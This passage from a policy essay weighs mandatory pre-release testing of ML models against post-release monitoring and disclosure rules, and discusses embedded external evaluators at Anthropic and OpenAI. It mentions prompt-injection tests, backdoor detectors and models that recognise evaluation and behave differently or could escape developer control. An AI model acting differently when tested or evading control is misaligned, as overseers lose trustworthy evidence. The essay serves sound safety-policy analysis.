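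In the newest large study, Zampetti and colleagues examined 53,925 open-source repositories, as described by Nirujan and colleagues. Developers had adopted tools for tracking experiments far more than tools for monitoring drift or validating a model after deployment. They readily adopted tools that helped immediately but resisted those that required restructuring their pipeline. Public repositories include many projects that never serve real users, so commercial practice may be better.

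However, OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early model versions before release since GPT-4, without any law requiring it. A few prominent developers have reputations to protect, so their behavior is a poor guide to what a hospital or an insurer would do. It is reasonable to believe that teams often skip the tests, but none of these studies measures how many teams attack their models or test them for leaks before release.

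### What a blocked release costs

The last premise is a comparison, and it can be written down. Let *q* be the chance that a candidate has a serious fault, *s* the chance that the test detects it, and *f* the chance that the test blocks a good candidate. Let *H* be the expected harm avoided by blocking a faulty candidate, *D* the cost of delaying a good one, and *T* the cost of running the test. Blocking on a failed test is worthwhile if

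*q* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *f* × *D* + *T*.

Suppose a leak by the email assistant would cost $1 million, a delay costs $10,000, and one candidate in 20 has a serious weakness. A prompt-injection test costs $5,000, detects 60% of serious weaknesses and blocks 10% of good candidates. For each candidate, the test prevents an expected loss of $30,000 and costs about $6,000, including delays, so failing it should block release.

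Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that the detector is as accurate as the one described earlier, which flagged 91.4% of tampered models and 9.7% of clean ones. The left side is then $914 and the right side is $969 before adding the cost of the scan, so the same owner, facing the same harm, should not let this detector block a release automatically. Apart from the detector's two rates, the figures are invented, and an owner's estimate of *q* will often be little better than a guess. The calculation still shows why a high detection rate is not enough to justify automatic blocking when faults are rare.

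Delaying a release can harm people as well as cost money. If a new hospital model would catch two more deteriorating patients a week, blocking it for a month means missing about eight. A release rule should be based on the harm from delays as well as the harm from releases.

### When a pass misleads

Critics of mandatory tests worry that a pass will make people careless. A nurse who hears that a model "passed its safety tests" may stop questioning its scores, and a manager may cut the budget for monitoring. The worry is reasonable, though nobody seems to have measured the effect. Reporting the result with its limits would partly address it. "No failures in 300 attempts, so the failure rate is probably below 1% on requests of this kind" is harder to mistake for a guarantee than a simple "pass".

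A mandatory test also gives developers a reason to prepare for that test. If a law listed 300 attacks, every developer would soon block those 300, and test results would improve faster than security. A rule can avoid this by requiring new attacks from someone who knows the defences, which a serious security test needs anyway. A language model may also recognise that it is being evaluated and behave differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this evaluation awareness among the reasons that testing only the final version before release is insufficient.

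Another of Apollo's reasons is that some of the worst harm could happen while a company uses a model internally, long before the public release. Apollo, which evaluates whether models covertly work against their developers, has an interest in promoting earlier access, but the point also applies on a smaller scale. If employees try out a candidate email assistant on their real mailboxes, a stranger can already attack it by email. The company should therefore run the injection and permission tests before the first trial with real mail rather than wait for promotion.

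Some tests are not yet valid. If a law had adopted the membership benchmarks that a word counter could beat, developers would have had to pay for meaningless results. Before a test can block a release, it should detect a deliberately planted fault and raise few alarms on models known to be sound. A test that cannot do this may still be useful for research, but failing it is a poor reason to withhold a model from patients.

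### Monitoring instead of gates

A more radical objection is that an owner might do better to spend less on tests before release and more on monitoring afterwards, if a model's behaviour shows only in use. Alenezi cites an interview study by Shankar and colleagues whose title includes "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production". The practitioners they interviewed coped by releasing in stages, rolling back quickly and continually evaluating models on live data.

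For ordinary changes in the inputs, monitoring after release is often more useful than testing before it. No test in 2019 could have reproduced the pandemic, and a hospital that had spent its whole budget on tests before release would have had no money left to detect the pandemic's effects on its model. Monitoring can also use evidence that isn't available before release. Nirujan and colleagues describe a registry for medical imaging that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports, compares them with the AI's outputs across several hospitals and sends disagreements to local staff for review. The extracted diagnoses can be wrong, but nobody has to label cases by hand.

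But monitoring can fail too. Nirujan and colleagues report that teams receiving many unclear alarms may start to ignore them or switch the monitor off. Alenezi cites experiments in which many practical methods for detecting shift failed silently. A monitor can also detect a problem too late. One phishing detector in the review noticed drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second, so about 41,000 requests could get through first. That is excellent for catching a drop in accuracy, but too slow for an assistant that sends confidential files, where even one request is too many.

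Monitoring is weakest against harm that doesn't show up in the measurements. An attacker who has copied a model can extract its training data on their own computer, and a backdoor does nothing until the attacker uses the trigger. Teams that prefer monitoring would still need rules, since the study of 53,925 repositories suggests that teams neglect monitoring as well. It makes sense to require tests before release where nobody can undo the harm, and to rely more on monitoring where the model's owner can detect the harm early and reverse it.

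### The burden on small firms

Testing costs depend mainly on the system and hardly at all on the number of customers. A $40,000 test programme adds 2 cents per user for a firm with two million users and $20 per user for a firm with 2,000. Uniform rules could therefore push small firms out of a market or make them buy everything from a few large suppliers.

It is fairer to set requirements by the harm a system could do than to exempt small firms, because a ten-person company can hold the medical files of a whole city. Some of the most reliable tests, such as checking permissions and comparing hashes, take only minutes. Small firms could share the expensive work, for example through a common collection of attacks that a trade body keeps up to date, as long as each firm runs them on its own system. Nirujan and colleagues describe quality gates that become stricter as a project matures. That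 would spread the cost, provided a project does not serve vulnerable people before it reaches the stricter gates.

### Developers who grade themselves

A mandatory test achieves little if the people who want the release choose the attacks, run them and report the result. Outsiders had already tested some of the largest AI companies' models before release, but in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and set out conditions for independence, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six people from METR work there and that the company cannot veto what they publish. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR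 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

Within weeks, Anthropic used its power to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to say that evidence had been redacted and to list the kinds affected. This is better than readers not knowing about the missing evidence, but they still cannot check it and have to trust METR's judgement.

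OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI with limited access, and may explain publicly what they could not examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the scheme falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

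These schemes mostly test whether powerful models could escape their developers' control, not whether a model leaks its training data or fails at a new hospital. They also work mainly through publication. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such schemes may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

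A hospital cannot host six evaluators for four months, but it can use parts of the idea. Transluce's pilot is the most useful example to follow, because reviewing existing tests takes less time than repeating them all. An outsider could read the hospital's test plan, check that the patients in the privacy test came from the right years, and run a few attacks that the developers have not seen. The contract should let the reviewer tell the hospital's board directly what they found and what they could not examine. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, pointed out in the EconoTimes report that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

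### Requiring a test and requiring a pass

A mandatory test can mean that the owner must run it and disclose the result, or that a bad result stops the release. Much of the disagreement about mandatory tests comes from confusing these two rules. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes a rule closer to the first. Model cards, the short documents that describe a model, would have a security section stating whether anyone had tested the model's security and what they found. An owner could comply by writing "no testing", but customers would see it.

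Requiring teams to disclose test results is easier to justify than requiring them to pass. A pass requirement needs a valid test, a defensible threshold and reason to think that the harm prevented outweighs the delay. A disclosure requirement directly addresses teams that skip tests, and nobody has to know the right pass mark. Results from an imperfect test can still be worth disclosing when its error rates are known, so the requirement could reasonably cover a backdoor scan with many false alarms.

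Disclosure works only if the reader can act on it. A company choosing between suppliers can reject the one with the worse result, but a patient on a ward cannot choose another risk model, and an insurer's customers will not read a model card before they make a claim. Somebody else needs the power to stop the release on their behalf. Owners can also comply with a disclosure rule by running a weak test, so the record has to include the attacks, who designed them and the number of attempts. Publishing the full details of an unrepaired weakness would help attackers, which is a reason to give the details to customers or a regulator and publish only a summary.

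Requiring a model to pass before release is already justified for some tests. If an email assistant sends a file to an unapproved address during a permission test, the failure is not in statistical doubt and is usually quick to fix. The same is true if a model file's hash does not match the supplier's. Prompt injection is a harder case, but if the assistant can send confidential files without approval, the harm is serious enough to justify a limit on the attack success rate, even though any particular limit is partly arbitrary.

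For most of the other tests, disclosure should come first. If many owners reported their results in the same form, along with any later incidents, researchers could find out which tests predict real failures. Regulators would then have the evidence they now lack for choosing pass marks.
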